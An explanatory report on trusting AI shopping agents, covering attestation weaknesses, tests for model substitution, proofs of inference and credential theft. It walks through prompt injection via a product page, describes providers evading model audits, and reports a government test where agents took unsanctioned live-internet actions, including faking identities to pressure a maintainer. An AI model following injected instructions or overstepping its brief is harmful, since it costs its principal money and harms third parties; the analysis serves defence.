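After fixing a flaw, a chip maker has to assume that someone has already copied keys from affected machines. If the keys stayed the same, a thief could keep signing false reports that the machine had the fix. AMD's first protected servers had this problem because each chip had a fixed attestation key.

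SEV-SNP ties the key to the firmware version. In simplified form, a chip with secret root r and firmware version v, a number from 0 to 255, starts from the value

k_v = H^(255−v)(r)

which means hashing r 255 − v times. Version 20 hashes it 235 times and version 21 hashes it 234 times. Hashing version 21's value once more gives version 20's, but a thief who steals version 20's value can't work back to version 21's. The mill can require version 21 or later, and AMD's certificates let it check which version a key belongs to.

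This design works well as long as r stays secret. But Shen and Qin extracted r, and anyone who has it can compute the value for every version, past and future. Updating the version number doesn't fix this, so it is safer for the mill to reject reports from Milan servers unless it has other reasons to trust whoever runs them.

Even when renewal works, relying parties have to insist on the new keys, which can shut out machines that haven't been updated. Research on the 2022 leak found that PowerDVD, a program for playing protected films, accepted reports from machines with known flaws because it couldn't count on ordinary users to update them. The mill might be tempted to do the same if half its customers' agents ran on old servers.

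The mill also can't control when the fix arrives. AMD dates its firmware fix for Mior to 12 August, but planned to give server makers the remaining part only in December, a month after the attack became public. The server makers then have to issue their own updates, and Orderly has to install them.

Renewing the key gives no lasting protection against an interposer, because whoever extracted the old key could extract the new one in the same way. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that microcode can't change the memory encryption in existing processors, so the weakness will remain for as long as the servers are in use.

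A key may have been stolen before the current owner bought the machine. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, a post on Intel's public forum, a user called Elod asked how a buyer could recover trust in a processor whose key someone might have taken months or years before installation, for example in a second-hand machine. The question had no replies. The Ritual engineer's analysis mentions a factory reset that gives an Intel machine a new identity. An honest owner could use it after buying a server and then lock the room. The mill gains little from the reset if it suspects the owner.

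### Who holds the machine?

In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, Schneier (2025) describes TEEs as an arrangement in which one party runs a chip, another secures it, and the data it processes belongs to a third. In the usual cloud arrangement, a hospital might rent a server with an Intel processor from Microsoft. The hospital chooses its host, and Microsoft has a reputation to lose.

If Orderly owns the server that runs Dana's agent, much of this separation disappears. The mill wants evidence it can trust even if Orderly is dishonest, but Orderly has the machine in its own building, with administrator access and as much time as it likes. It could attach an interposer without getting past a guard or hiding the device from anyone. The chip maker is the only outside party left, and its guarantee excludes physical attacks.

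Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, notes that threat models for confidential computing have always excluded physical attacks. That is defensible for a product meant to sit in a guarded data centre. Language models need a lot of protected memory, but keeping memory private, unaltered and current adds heavy overhead at the scale of a server. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel used weaker encryption on servers than it had on personal computers so that it could raise the protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

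Buyers often get a different description of what enclaves protect against, and *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) collects examples. Meta describes TEEs as protecting against "anyone else with physical access to the hardware", and an Anthropic post about using them for private chats says an enclave "includes protections against physical attacks". Microsoft's marketing doesn't mention that physical attacks are excluded. A mill that relied on such descriptions could reasonably conclude that it didn't matter where Orderly kept its servers.

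If a cheaper model saved Orderly two cents per order, the $159 of parts for DDRop would pay for themselves after about 8,000 orders, not counting labour and skill. Skill is also becoming less of a barrier because De Meulemeester and colleagues have published their designs, partly so that others can test defences.

### Moving the machine to a cloud

The most practical defense is for Orderly to rent its servers. If it used AWS's Nitro Enclaves, for example, AWS would keep the machine and sign the report. To attach an interposer, Orderly would have to break into a guarded building or corrupt an employee, and AWS has little reason to help it cheat a mill. But the mill would then depend on AWS for the hardware, the hypervisor and the signature. According to the Ritual engineer's analysis, Nitro offers no protection against an AWS insider with physical access.

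Renting isn't enough if the mill can't tell that Orderly has done so. The analysis found large differences between providers:

- AWS signs Nitro reports itself, so a valid report comes from an AWS machine.
- Microsoft's Azure adds its own signature to show that a virtual machine runs in Azure. The chip's measurement covers a layer of Microsoft's software, which outsiders can't fully check against its published source.
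- Google's ordinary TDX and SEV-SNP machines had no Google signature that tied the hardware to its data centres. Someone could run Google's published start-up firmware at home and get a report that looked the same. Google was reportedly working on a remedy, and its separate service for packaged programs, Confidential Space, does issue signed statements.

A reader of the analysis objected that it first explained why nobody should trust TEEs and then recommended trusting three cloud companies. The author replied that the physical attacks matter when an attacker has the machine, and that a cloud company's signature shows that no attacker does. The reply is right about Orderly, but the objection has some merit for the cloud companies themselves. De Meulemeester and colleagues list rogue technicians, tampering during delivery, and government-compelled access among the ways an interposer could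 reach a data centre, while Mior and Fabricked don't require a technician.

Dionna Glaze, who worked on Google's firmware before moving to Apple, thinks removing the host from the parties one has to trust is a bad goal. She sees the technology's purpose as making it technically too expensive to hand over customers' data. For a 390-euro flour order, raising that cost is probably all the mill needs.

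### Proving where a server is

An ordinary report from a chip describes software but does not include an address. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) makes the same observation about Sardar's work on diverted connections, a problem that also affected Meta's system for processing WhatsApp messages privately. Several projects aim to add evidence of location, usually by having someone confirm who controls the machine.

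*Proof of Cloud* (2025) combines the chip maker's root of trust with the cloud provider's. A second security component, certified by the provider, keeps its own measurements of the machine. The verifier compares those that also appear in the chip's report, to check that both describe the same machine. Flashbots, which runs blockchain services on such machines, helped design the protocol and says it reduces what users have to trust. The prototype, which used Intel TDX in Google's cloud, assumes that the provider issued the second component's certificate. A mistaken or dishonest provider could therefore still vouch for a machine outside its data centers.

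Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement is simpler. A company signs the identity number of each processor it controls, and a verifier looks for the same number in the chip's report. Smaller hosting firms could use it too, so Orderly wouldn't have to rent from one of the largest clouds. When the Ritual engineer wrote the analysis, Intel had published the specification but not the tools, and nobody had announced an equivalent for AMD. The signature shows only who claims the processor. If Orderly signs for its own machines, the signature doesn't protect the mill from Orderly. The mill would have to decide which hosting firms to trust, as browser makers do with certificate authorities.

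A separate alliance, also called Proof of Cloud, sends human witnesses to confirm that a machine belongs to a particular provider. Their check doesn't depend on the provider's signature, but visiting every processor takes a lot of work, and a witness can't rule out that somebody will open the machine later.

### Admitting only known machines

Chuang and colleagues suggest a stricter rule, that users accept only specific processors they know are in secure places. Secret Network had already done something similar when WireTap became public. It stopped accepting new machines, listed the known ones and replaced its master key. It planned to let machines in Azure join without individual approval and other machines join after a vote.

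According to the Ritual engineer's analysis, every affected network that published a response either already restricted who could join or began to do so. These networks had used attestation so that any stranger with a valid report could join without permission, and they concluded that attestation alone wasn't enough for this.

If the mill relies on a list of approved machines, it has to trust whoever keeps the list. The list could also be out of date. The mill could turn away Dana's agent because Orderly bought a new server that morning, or accept a machine that might have moved to another building since it was approved a year ago. The mill could manage a list for two or three regular customers, but for agents it has never met it would need a registry, which would have the same problems of power and error as a registry of operators.

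### No confirmed forgeries so far

There is no publicly confirmed case of a criminal or dishonest operator using a forged attestation report for gain, which is mildly reassuring about large clouds. Installing an interposer in a guarded data centre would require several people to keep quiet. SecurityWeek judged StackWarp unlikely to be used in the wild, although a rogue cloud employee could carry out the attack.

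The absence of known attacks is much weaker evidence about operators with their own machines, because an attack by one of them would probably go unnoticed. A report signed with a stolen key looks exactly like a genuine one, and the machine that lost the key keeps working. When Secret Network's master key leaked in 2022, the researchers warned that nobody could know how many people had already decrypted its transactions. After WireTap, the network replaced its key although it had no evidence of theft.

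The false certificates for Google were discovered because Chrome had a list of the keys to expect. The mill has no such list for Orderly's processors, and chips' reports don't generally appear in a log that outsiders could search. Until recently, forgers also had little to gain, since few sellers based decisions on a buyer's attestation. If mills start giving discounts or credit to agents with a good report, the lack of known forgeries so far will be a poor guide to how many to expect.

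## Testing a model's identity from its answers or by proof of computation

A relying party that can't rely on a chip's report can test the model instead. Often there is no such report. In the guardrail experiment, for example, GPT-5.1 ran on servers outside the enclave. Testing a model's answers requires no special hardware and no help from whoever runs the model. Orderly, which pays for access to a model it can't inspect, may want such a test as much as the mill does.

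Asking a model its name is not a reliable way to identify it. An operator can put any name in the system prompt, and a model may get its own name wrong if its training data included another model's conversations. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, add that the question doesn't distinguish between a model's sizes or versions. It also doesn't reveal a quantized copy, which stores each weight in fewer bits so that it costs less to run.

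Some sellers seem to swap models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models sold by three popular "shadow APIs", services that resell access to well-known models without documenting where they get it. Eleven failed an identity check, and three more gave answers unusually far from the official ones. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google's own API and about 37% through the resellers. Most shadow APIs have no identifiable owner, so these results are weak evidence about established companies.

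### Comparing two sets of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats checking a model's identity as a standard statistical problem. The auditor sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted reference copy of the model, collects several answers to each prompt from both, and tests whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same source.

To compare two answers, the test counts the positions at which they have the same character. Let A be the average count over many pairs of answers to the same prompt. The test statistic is

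M = A(reference, reference) + A(service, service) − 2 × A(reference, service)

Suppose two reference answers match in 20 positions on average, two service answers also match in 20, but a reference answer and a service answer match in only 14. Then M = 20 + 20 − 2 × 14 = 12. If both sources run the same model with the same settings, the three averages should be nearly equal and M close to zero.

M is never exactly zero, because models choose their words partly at random. The auditor therefore shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and recalculates M each time. If the original M is larger than 95% of the shuffled values, the auditor concludes that the sources differ and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm.

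Gao and colleagues tried this on Llama and Mistral models that they had quantized or watermarked themselves. With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test detected a typical alteration 77.4% of the time. It detected a swap to a completely different model every time, except between some pairs of Llama models, where the rate was about three-quarters.

They then tested 31 endpoints (addresses at which a company serves a model) that nine companies ran for four Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven deviated from Meta's published weights. The result is now dated, and a deviation doesn't prove that a company swapped the model, since it may have quantized the weights or applied a setting differently. But some deviations were large. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5-Turbo was.

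### When only some requests go to a substitute

A dishonest provider can serve the real model most of the time and a cheap one for the rest. If it diverts a share q of requests at random, the difference between the two average answers shrinks by a factor of q. M measures a squared distance, so it shrinks by q²:

M(mixed) = q² × M(full substitution)

At q = 10%, M is a hundredth of its value under a full swap. The random variation in M is roughly inversely proportional to the number of answers, so the auditor needs about a hundred times as many, or 25,000 if 250 would be enough to detect a full swap. If the provider recognises the test prompts and sends them all to the real model, q is zero during the test and the auditor can't detect the substitution, however many answers it collects.

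According to Zhu and colleagues, Cai and colleagues showed in 2025 that providers can escape detection with quantized copies, random substitution and special treatment of benchmark questions. Honest providers can also fail these tests. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) conclude from Cai and colleagues' work that simple comparisons are unreliable because answers also depend on the settings and the provider's software.

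Zhu and colleagues designed their rank-based test to be harder to recognise. It sends 100 ordinary user questions to the service, once each. The auditor runs the reference model on its own machine and generates 100 answers to each question. It then scores every answer by how far down the reference model's list of likely next words each chosen word was. For each question, it computes

r = share of the 100 reference answers that score lower than the service's answer

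with ties broken at random. If the service runs the same model, r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the 100 values of r bunch together, the service is running something else.

Zhu and colleagues measured their test's detection rate as the share of requests sent to a substitute rose from none to all, and averaged the results. For 4-bit copies of three models, their test averaged between 39% and 64%, compared with 21% to 63% for Gao and colleagues' test. For 8-bit copies, both tests mostly failed. That failure matters to Orderly, which may be paying full price for a cheaper copy. It probably matters less to the mill, because a copy so hard to tell from the original is likely to bargain in much the same way.

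In a trial on commercial services, the older test rejected a Mistral endpoint every time because the service left out the space at the start of each answer. Once Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the rejection rate fell to 21%.

### Fingerprints from one-word answers

Language models are bad at choosing at random, and each is bad in its own way. Asked thirty times for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 preferred 47. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, used this habit to fingerprint 165 models. The fingerprint records how often a model gives each answer to ten such requests in four languages. Bruckner compares two sets of frequencies, p and q, with the Jensen–Shannon divergence

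JSD(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − (H(p) + H(q))/2

where H is the entropy, a measure in bits of how spread out the answers are. It is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if the models have no answer in common. The auditor averages the divergence over the requests and accepts the claimed identity if the result is below a threshold.

With the threshold set to make the two error rates equal, the test rejected 7.3% of genuine models and accepted 7.3% of impostors. With about 120 queries instead of the full set, both rates were 10.6%.

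Those rates are low enough to pick out services for a closer look but too high to justify accusing any of them. If 50 services in a thousand cheat, the full test catches about 46 of them and also flags 69 honest ones. The same model can also look different when two companies serve it. Of the 34 such pairs Bruckner compared, ten were further apart than some pairs of different models. The most striking match was between Palmyra X5, which the company Writer sells as its own model, and an openly available Qwen model. They were about as close as two samples from a single model typically are.

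Miao and colleagues applied a similar idea in October 2026 to relays, services that pass requests on to many companies' models. Their audit uses five multiple-choice questions and asks each one 50 times. For each question, it compares how often each answer occurred (O) with how often it should have occurred if the relay and the official service ran the same model (E):

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

The audit converts each χ² into a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large arising by chance. It then combines the five p-values so that one revealing question can outweigh the others. If four p-values are 0.5 and the fifth is 0.001, the combined value is 0.005, well below the usual cut-off of 0.05.

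The audit reached the right conclusion more than 99.5% of the time in the four cases that Miao and colleagues examined most closely, which included Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. It cost between 0.3 and 4.8 US cents, plus a one-time cost of up to a dollar to collect the reference answers. It can also estimate what share of requests a relay diverts. In simulations with half the requests diverted, the typical error was about six percentage points with 50 answers per question and less than two with 500.

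The audit is much less reliable if the relay serves the right model with different instructions. Miao and colleagues tested 26 changes to the instructions. After moderate changes, such as a request for machine-readable answers, DeepSeek Flash passed at most 1% of its audits. GPT-6 Sol failed every audit after larger changes, such as a new persona or a long added context.

### A hidden mark in the reasoning summary

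If the provider cooperates, an auditor can plant evidence in advance. Several companies hide their models' full reasoning but show users a short summary of it. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, put a watermark in that summary. The auditor gives each model a secret list containing about 30% of its vocabulary and trains a small add-on that makes the summaries favour those words. To check a summary, it counts the listed words (C) and computes

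Z = (C − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the average and spread of that count in genuine summaries of the same length. A low Z suggests that another model wrote the summary.

The mark survived shuffled sentences and deleted words, but translating the summary into another language and back cut average detection from over 99% to 79%. A substitute model trained on genuine summaries passed as the real one in up to 63% of attempts. The mark also identifies only the model that wrote the summary, so a provider could use the advertised model for the summary and a cheaper one for the answer.

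| Test | Models in the experiments | Requests per test | Errors | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Five Llama and Mistral models, 7 to 70 billion weights | 250 | Misses 23% of typical alterations; 5% false alarms | Answers from a trusted copy |
| Zhu and colleagues | Llama, Mistral and Gemma, mostly 2 to 11 billion | 100 | Misses most 8-bit copies; 5% false alarms | The weights, on its own machine |
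| Bruckner | 165 | About 120, or 600 for the full set | 10.6% each way, or 7.3% | A trusted copy; reasoning switched off |
| Miao and colleagues | 16 from ten families | 250 | Under 0.5% in four cases, with unchanged settings | A trusted copy; reasoning off or at its lowest |
| Zhang, Sun and colleagues | Four, 1.5 to 7 billion | One summary | Misses up to 2.5% on average, 12.6% for the hardest pair; 1% false alarms | The provider's cooperation |

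### Proving the computation

A cryptographic proof of inference replaces the statistics with mathematics. It works in four steps:

1. The model's owner publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them, much as a hash does.
2. The provider runs the model and writes the computation as a very large set of equations.
3. It produces a proof that weights matching the commitment turn this input into this output.
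4. The relying party checks the proof without running the model.

Checking a computation can take much less work than repeating it. Most of a language model's work is multiplying large matrices, which are tables of numbers. If a provider reports that the product of A and B is C, recomputing it takes about n³ multiplications for matrices with n rows and columns. The relying party can instead choose a random column of numbers r and compare A(Br) with Cr, which takes about 3n² multiplications. For n = 5,000, that is about 1,700 times less work, and a wrong C almost never passes. Real proof systems use more elaborate versions of this check and also cover the steps between multiplications. A zero-knowledge proof also keeps the model's weights secret.

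Producing the proof is the slow part. In 2024 Gao and colleagues dismissed these methods as far too slow for language models, citing a system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image model. Proving times have fallen a great deal since then. They are usually given per token, meaning a word fragment that a model reads or writes, not an access token.

| Proof system | Model | Proving time | Hardware |
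|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | GPT-2 Large, 0.8 billion weights | 526 seconds for 16 tokens | 32 processor threads |
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion | About 0.4 seconds per token | One A100 graphics processor |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | About 0.016 to 0.024 seconds per token | One newer graphics processor |

The first row comes from *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026). The other two are calculated from rates in *Sable* (2026). If a negotiating message involves 2,000 tokens, including everything the model has to read first, Sable would need roughly 30 to 50 seconds to prove the computation, and zkLLM about 13 minutes. The flour isn't due until tomorrow, so the mill could wait for either proof.

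Sable is not zero-knowledge, however, so it suits open models better than secret ones. Another system, FlashProve, keeps the weights secret and has handled a much larger model, one that uses only some of its weights for each token. *Sable* puts its running time at 0.56 trillionths of a second per token for each weight used. For a model that uses 40 billion weights for each token, that would be about 0.022 seconds per token.

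Short messages may take longer to prove per token than these rates indicate. In the GPT-2 experiments, going from 4 to 32 tokens multiplied the proving time by only 1.8, so much of the work doesn't depend on the length of the text. *NanoZK* (2026) uses separate proofs for parts of each layer, which keeps each proof under four kilobytes. Its reported tests cover layers up to 768 numbers wide, while layers in large models are several thousand wide.

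Checking a sample of the computation is faster than proving all of it. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to all the intermediate values of a computation, then reveals the ones along one path through the network. For Llama 2 7B, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, whereas a full zkLLM proof took 388 seconds. The sampled proof is larger, at 3.4 megabytes, and reveals some of the weights. A single check could also miss cheating elsewhere in the network.

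SVIP, a protocol from 2024, forgoes mathematical proof to run faster. The provider returns its answer with a compressed version of the model's internal state. A small network, trained for that model by a trusted party, checks whether this state fits the question and a secret. A different model produces a different state and should fail the check. The method requires the provider's cooperation. Because a provider might train a smaller model to imitate the expected state, the protocol uses secrets and renews them.

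### What the mill could learn from a few messages

Except for the watermark, the statistical tests assume an auditor who can ask a model anything, a hundred times or more. The mill's agent receives perhaps six messages, all about flour. Gao and colleagues' test compares only answers to the same prompt, but nearly every message in a negotiation responds to something new. The mill's agent could ask for a random number once, but it could hardly do so 120 times, and Orderly has good reason to make its agent ignore questions unrelated to the order.

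Orderly's system prompt is a bigger obstacle. It probably changes the model's answers at least as much as the added personas that made GPT-6 Sol fail every audit. For a fair comparison, the mill would need answers from the same model under the same instructions. Orderly won't want to reveal those instructions because they may include Dana's 400-euro limit. Agents also usually reason before answering, and Bruckner excluded answers produced this way because they come from a different process than the one the fingerprint records.

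The agent may use several models, leaving no single one to identify. Orderly could, without deceiving anyone, use a large model to negotiate and a small one to write the confirmation. In a statistical test, that would look the same as a provider diverting some requests to a cheaper model.

Zhu and colleagues' test suits the mill best, since it works with ordinary messages and needs only one answer to each. If the model is open and Orderly discloses everything the model read before writing each message, the mill could score the messages against its own copy of the model. At six messages an order, it would have 100 messages after about 17 orders. By then it would also know whether the agent's orders get paid, which is probably more useful than the test result.

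These tests are therefore most useful to Orderly, for checking its supplier. Orderly chooses the prompts and settings, and it can repeat a 250-question audit every week for a few cents. It needs to repeat the audit because, as Zhang, Jiang and colleagues caution, a service that passes may later change its model. The mill could ask for the results, but if it already doubts Orderly's honesty, it has little reason to believe them.

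Cryptographic proofs suit agents better because they work for any prompt, and a zero-knowledge proof can keep the prompt secret. But an agent may call its model thirty times for one order, and at 2,000 tokens a call, Sable would need 16 to 24 minutes to prove all thirty calls. If the model is closed, only the company that holds the weights can produce the proofs.

Like an attestation report, a proof doesn't show whether the model was misled. Otsuka and colleagues point out that an attacker can inject instructions into an agent's prompt without changing the model. If a web page tricked Dana's agent this way into offering 600 euros, the proof would still verify.

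## What a valid credential leaves unproved

Even if every certificate, token and hardware report in the flour order is valid, the mill can be wrong about whether Dana wants the flour. A thief may be using her credentials, or her own agent may be following a stranger's instructions or making a mistake. An agent can also bypass the checks by shopping with her ordinary login and presenting no credential of its own.

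### Stolen tokens and exposed keys

Drift, made by Salesloft, is an AI chat agent for sales teams. It holds OAuth tokens that give it access to its customers' records at Salesforce, which stores sales data for businesses. From 8 August to at least 18 August 2025, a thief used stolen copies of these tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' records, according to Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*. They found no flaw in Salesforce's core platform, which had received valid tokens for an application its customers had approved. CyberScoop reports that Google counted more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

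The thief searched the exported data for passwords and keys to other services, so one stolen token could expose many other credentials. Salesloft first indicated that customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce were safe, but on 28 August Google reported that the thief had also used tokens for Drift Email to get into a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google advised all Drift customers to treat every token connected to the platform as potentially stolen.

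Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, exposed the keys of 1.5 million agents through a misconfigured database, according to *Hacking Moltbook* by the security company Wiz. The database also exposed private messages, some containing keys to OpenAI's services, and 35,000 email addresses. Anyone who copied an agent's key could post and send messages as that agent. Wiz reported the fault on 31 January 2026, and Moltbook closed the last exposed table within three hours. But closing a database doesn't cancel keys already copied, and Wiz's timeline doesn't include revoking them. The researcher Jameson O'Reilly found the same fault independently, so Wiz was not the only outsider who could have copied the keys.

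| Credentials | Known extent | Start of the count | End of the count | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift tokens for Salesforce | Over 700 organisations potentially affected | First known misuse, 8 August 2025 | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke all tokens, 20 August | 12 days |
| Drift Email tokens | A very small number of email accounts | Known misuse, 9 August 2025 | Google reports that it has revoked them, 28 August | Up to 19 days |
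| Moltbook keys | 1.5 million agents | Wiz's report, 22:06 UTC on 31 January 2026 | Moltbook closes the table of keys, 23:29 | 83 minutes, without any reported revocation |

Even a key that had not been stolen proved little at Moltbook. The site's 1.5 million agents belonged to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 each, and it had no way to distinguish an AI agent from a person running a script.

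Short-lived tokens would reduce the damage from such thefts. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026) recommends lifetimes of minutes for most agent tasks, but reports that some companies store four-month tokens for their agents. A short lifetime doesn't help if the thief also has a refresh token, which software uses to obtain new access tokens. Salesloft had to revoke both access and refresh tokens.

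The relying party may also notice that a valid token is coming from an unusual network address. Of the 20 addresses that Larsen and colleagues published, 18 belonged to Tor, a network that hides where its users are. A sales tool has little reason to use Tor, so Salesforce's customers could have treated those requests as suspicious. A more careful thief would have used ordinary addresses. A mill would also find it harder to spot unusual addresses for an agent that may run in any data centre.

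### Valid orders from a hijacked agent

A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, and it can mistake the material for instructions. In a prompt injection, somebody puts instructions into a web page, email or message that an agent will read, and the model follows them as if they came from its principal. The OpenID Foundation warns that such instructions can also appear in the descriptions an agent reads to decide how to use outside tools. It cites demonstrations by Invariant Labs that extracted login keys and configuration files from the AI applications Claude Desktop and Cursor. A tool can also be harmless at first and change later, so inspecting it once isn't enough.

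Moltbook's open database would have allowed injection as well as theft. Wiz found that after the first repair, anyone could still edit existing posts, which thousands of agents read.

Suppose a dishonest mill's product page contains text that leads Dana's agent to pay 400 euros for stale flour, when it could have had fresh flour for 390. Her agent's order passes every check described so far:

- Orderly's signature is genuine, because Orderly's software signs whatever order the model produces.
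- The agent proves possession of the right key, because it really does hold that key.
- Dana's permission is authentic and covers flour for up to 400 euros.
- The attestation report contains the approved measurement, because the injected text arrived as data after the program had loaded.

The software adds the signature after the model has decided, so the signature can't show what influenced the model. If the text had persuaded the agent to offer 600 euros, the mill's check of Dana's permission would have caught the offer. The permission limits how much an injection can cost her, but a careful attacker will stay within that limit.

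The mill is also at risk because its selling agent reads whatever customers' agents send. If a message leads that agent to accept four euros for a lorryload, the mill's software will sign a checkout at that price. The mill would then have to argue that its own valid signature shouldn't bind it.

In Nguyen and Husain's simulation of agents sending each other requests, 16% of attacks still succeeded with all the defences in place. Some of those attacks tampered with the agents themselves, so the figure covers more than prompt injection.

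### Agents that exceed their brief unprompted

An agent can also go wrong without an attacker. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models in July 2026. In ten of those runs, or 8%, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. Of the 19 such actions the institute counted, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with some safeguards disabled, took two.

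The 8% is a poor guide to how often a shopping agent would misbehave, because the test called for hacking. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* reports that the institute itself cautioned that its design choices had encouraged the behaviour. In a September assessment of earlier incidents in cybersecurity tests, Anthropic judged such conduct unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out an attack. But it found that Mythos 5 still took offensive actions after the company edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was not a simulation, even though the model acknowledged that real harm was now more likely.

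Dana's agent could also exceed its brief in much smaller ways. It might buy rye flour because the wheat was sold out, or agree to a delivery time when the bakery is closed. If her permission covers flour without specifying the type, the rye order is validly signed and within her limit. The mill has no reason to question it, and Dana may not find out until she opens a sack.

### Agents that present nothing

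All the schemes for identifying agents depend on the operator wanting its agent identified. Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity, has a built-in agent that can shop for its user. The browser runs on the user's computer, and the agent sends pictures of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. When the agent shops on Amazon, Amazon's servers receive requests from a customer's browser, logged in to that customer's account.

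Before the Comet browser's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not allow Perplexity's agents in its shop. *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026), the appeals court's opinion, treats Perplexity's refusal to identify the agent in the browser's User-Agent line as central to the dispute. That line can be forged, but an honest entry would have let Amazon recognise the agent and block it. Perplexity therefore had a good commercial reason not to identify its agent, as would any operator that expects to be refused.

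Amazon's complaint alleges that the company put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that Perplexity released a version of Comet within 24 hours that evaded it, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly changed how the agent appeared. That October, Amazon's lawyer accused Perplexity of persistently refusing to operate transparently (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*). Amazon sued in November under the federal anti-hacking law and its California counterpart, and a district court granted an injunction in March 2026. An appeals court suspended the injunction while it considered the case.

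The main dispute was over who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. Amazon argued that Perplexity had, because its servers direct an agent that works on its own. Perplexity compared the agent to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and card number without making Apple the shopper. On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals sided with Perplexity and lifted the injunction. In the opinion, Smith treated the agent as a tool with which the user gains access, and noted that Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. Smith added that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary customers to criminal liability for using Perplexity's browser.

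The decision covers only "access" under those two laws and the facts then before the court. It leaves open whether Perplexity could be liable for the agent's actions in other ways, and Amazon remains free to regulate its shop through its terms of service. In the latest ruling, on 10 September, the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block the agent and left the August decision in place, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

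Amazon has since turned to contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes an amended complaint, filed on 21 September, that accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from its own servers contradicted. Amazon had also just blocked Muse, Meta's new assistant. Amazon says Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had declined to remove Amazon from Muse, and had said at launch that Muse can't see people's passwords.

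Amazon argues that an agent should operate openly and respect a shop's decision to refuse it, as a delivery app should with a restaurant. Dana might reply that she is the customer, not a delivery company. Amazon also sells its own AI agents, so a rule that let it turn away all others would protect its customers' passwords but also shield its own agents from competition. Still, a shop can fairly complain when an agent doesn't identify itself, because the shop then can't tell the agent's mistakes from the customer's or set different limits for the two.

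An undeclared agent can also pose as people who don't exist. In the most serious of the 19 actions in the AI Security Institute's test, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and created fake online identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and the institute knows of no real-world harm, according to an institute statement quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons. The refusal kept the code out even though nobody had established who was behind the accounts. A personhood credential could have made the supporters harder to invent, but a real person can vouch for bad code too.

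### Limits on the transaction

Loosemore (2026) builds on the same idea in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for the consultancy Public Digital. He wants services to check any evidence an agent has, and to limit consequential actions whether or not it has any. The limits are a spending cap, a fresh confirmation from the person, a receipt and a way to undo the result. An audit record linking an action to the agent and permission behind it helps with any later investigation.

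| Reply | Stolen credential | Hijacked or mistaken agent | Agent that presents nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | Limits the loss | Limits the loss | Limits the loss if the mill caps Dana's account itself |
| Fresh confirmation | Stops the order if the question reaches Dana and not the thief | Stops the order if Dana notices what is wrong | Stops the order if the agent can't answer for her |
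| Receipt | Alerts Dana to an order she didn't place | Lets Dana spot the wrong flour or price | Alerts Dana, whoever clicked |
| Reversal | Undoes the order until delivery, and perhaps after | The same | The same |
| Audit record | Shows which credential to revoke and which orders to review | Can show what the agent read before it ordered | Shows little more than Dana's login |

A cap on each customer's orders can still allow a large total loss. If a thief took the permissions of 700 bakeries, each with a 400-euro limit, the thief could order flour worth 280,000 euros without exceeding any of them. The mill would also need a limit on total orders from one operator, or an alarm when hundreds of bakeries suddenly order flour to new addresses. A cap in euros would not have limited the Drift theft, where the thief took data. The equivalent there is a limit on how many records one application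 can export in an hour.

Whether a fresh confirmation shows that Dana approved an order depends on how the request reaches her. If her agent operates her browser, it can press a "confirm" button as easily as the "buy" button. A message to her phone is better, though Loosemore points out that some agents also work inside phone apps or use the phone's permissions. Asking only about large or unusual orders would avoid the reflexive approvals that South predicts, but it would have missed the stale flour.

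Receipts and reversal work for mistakes the mill can still correct. It can cancel an order before the lorry leaves, or take back unopened sacks. A company can't recall exported customer records, so a limit or confirmation has to come before the export.

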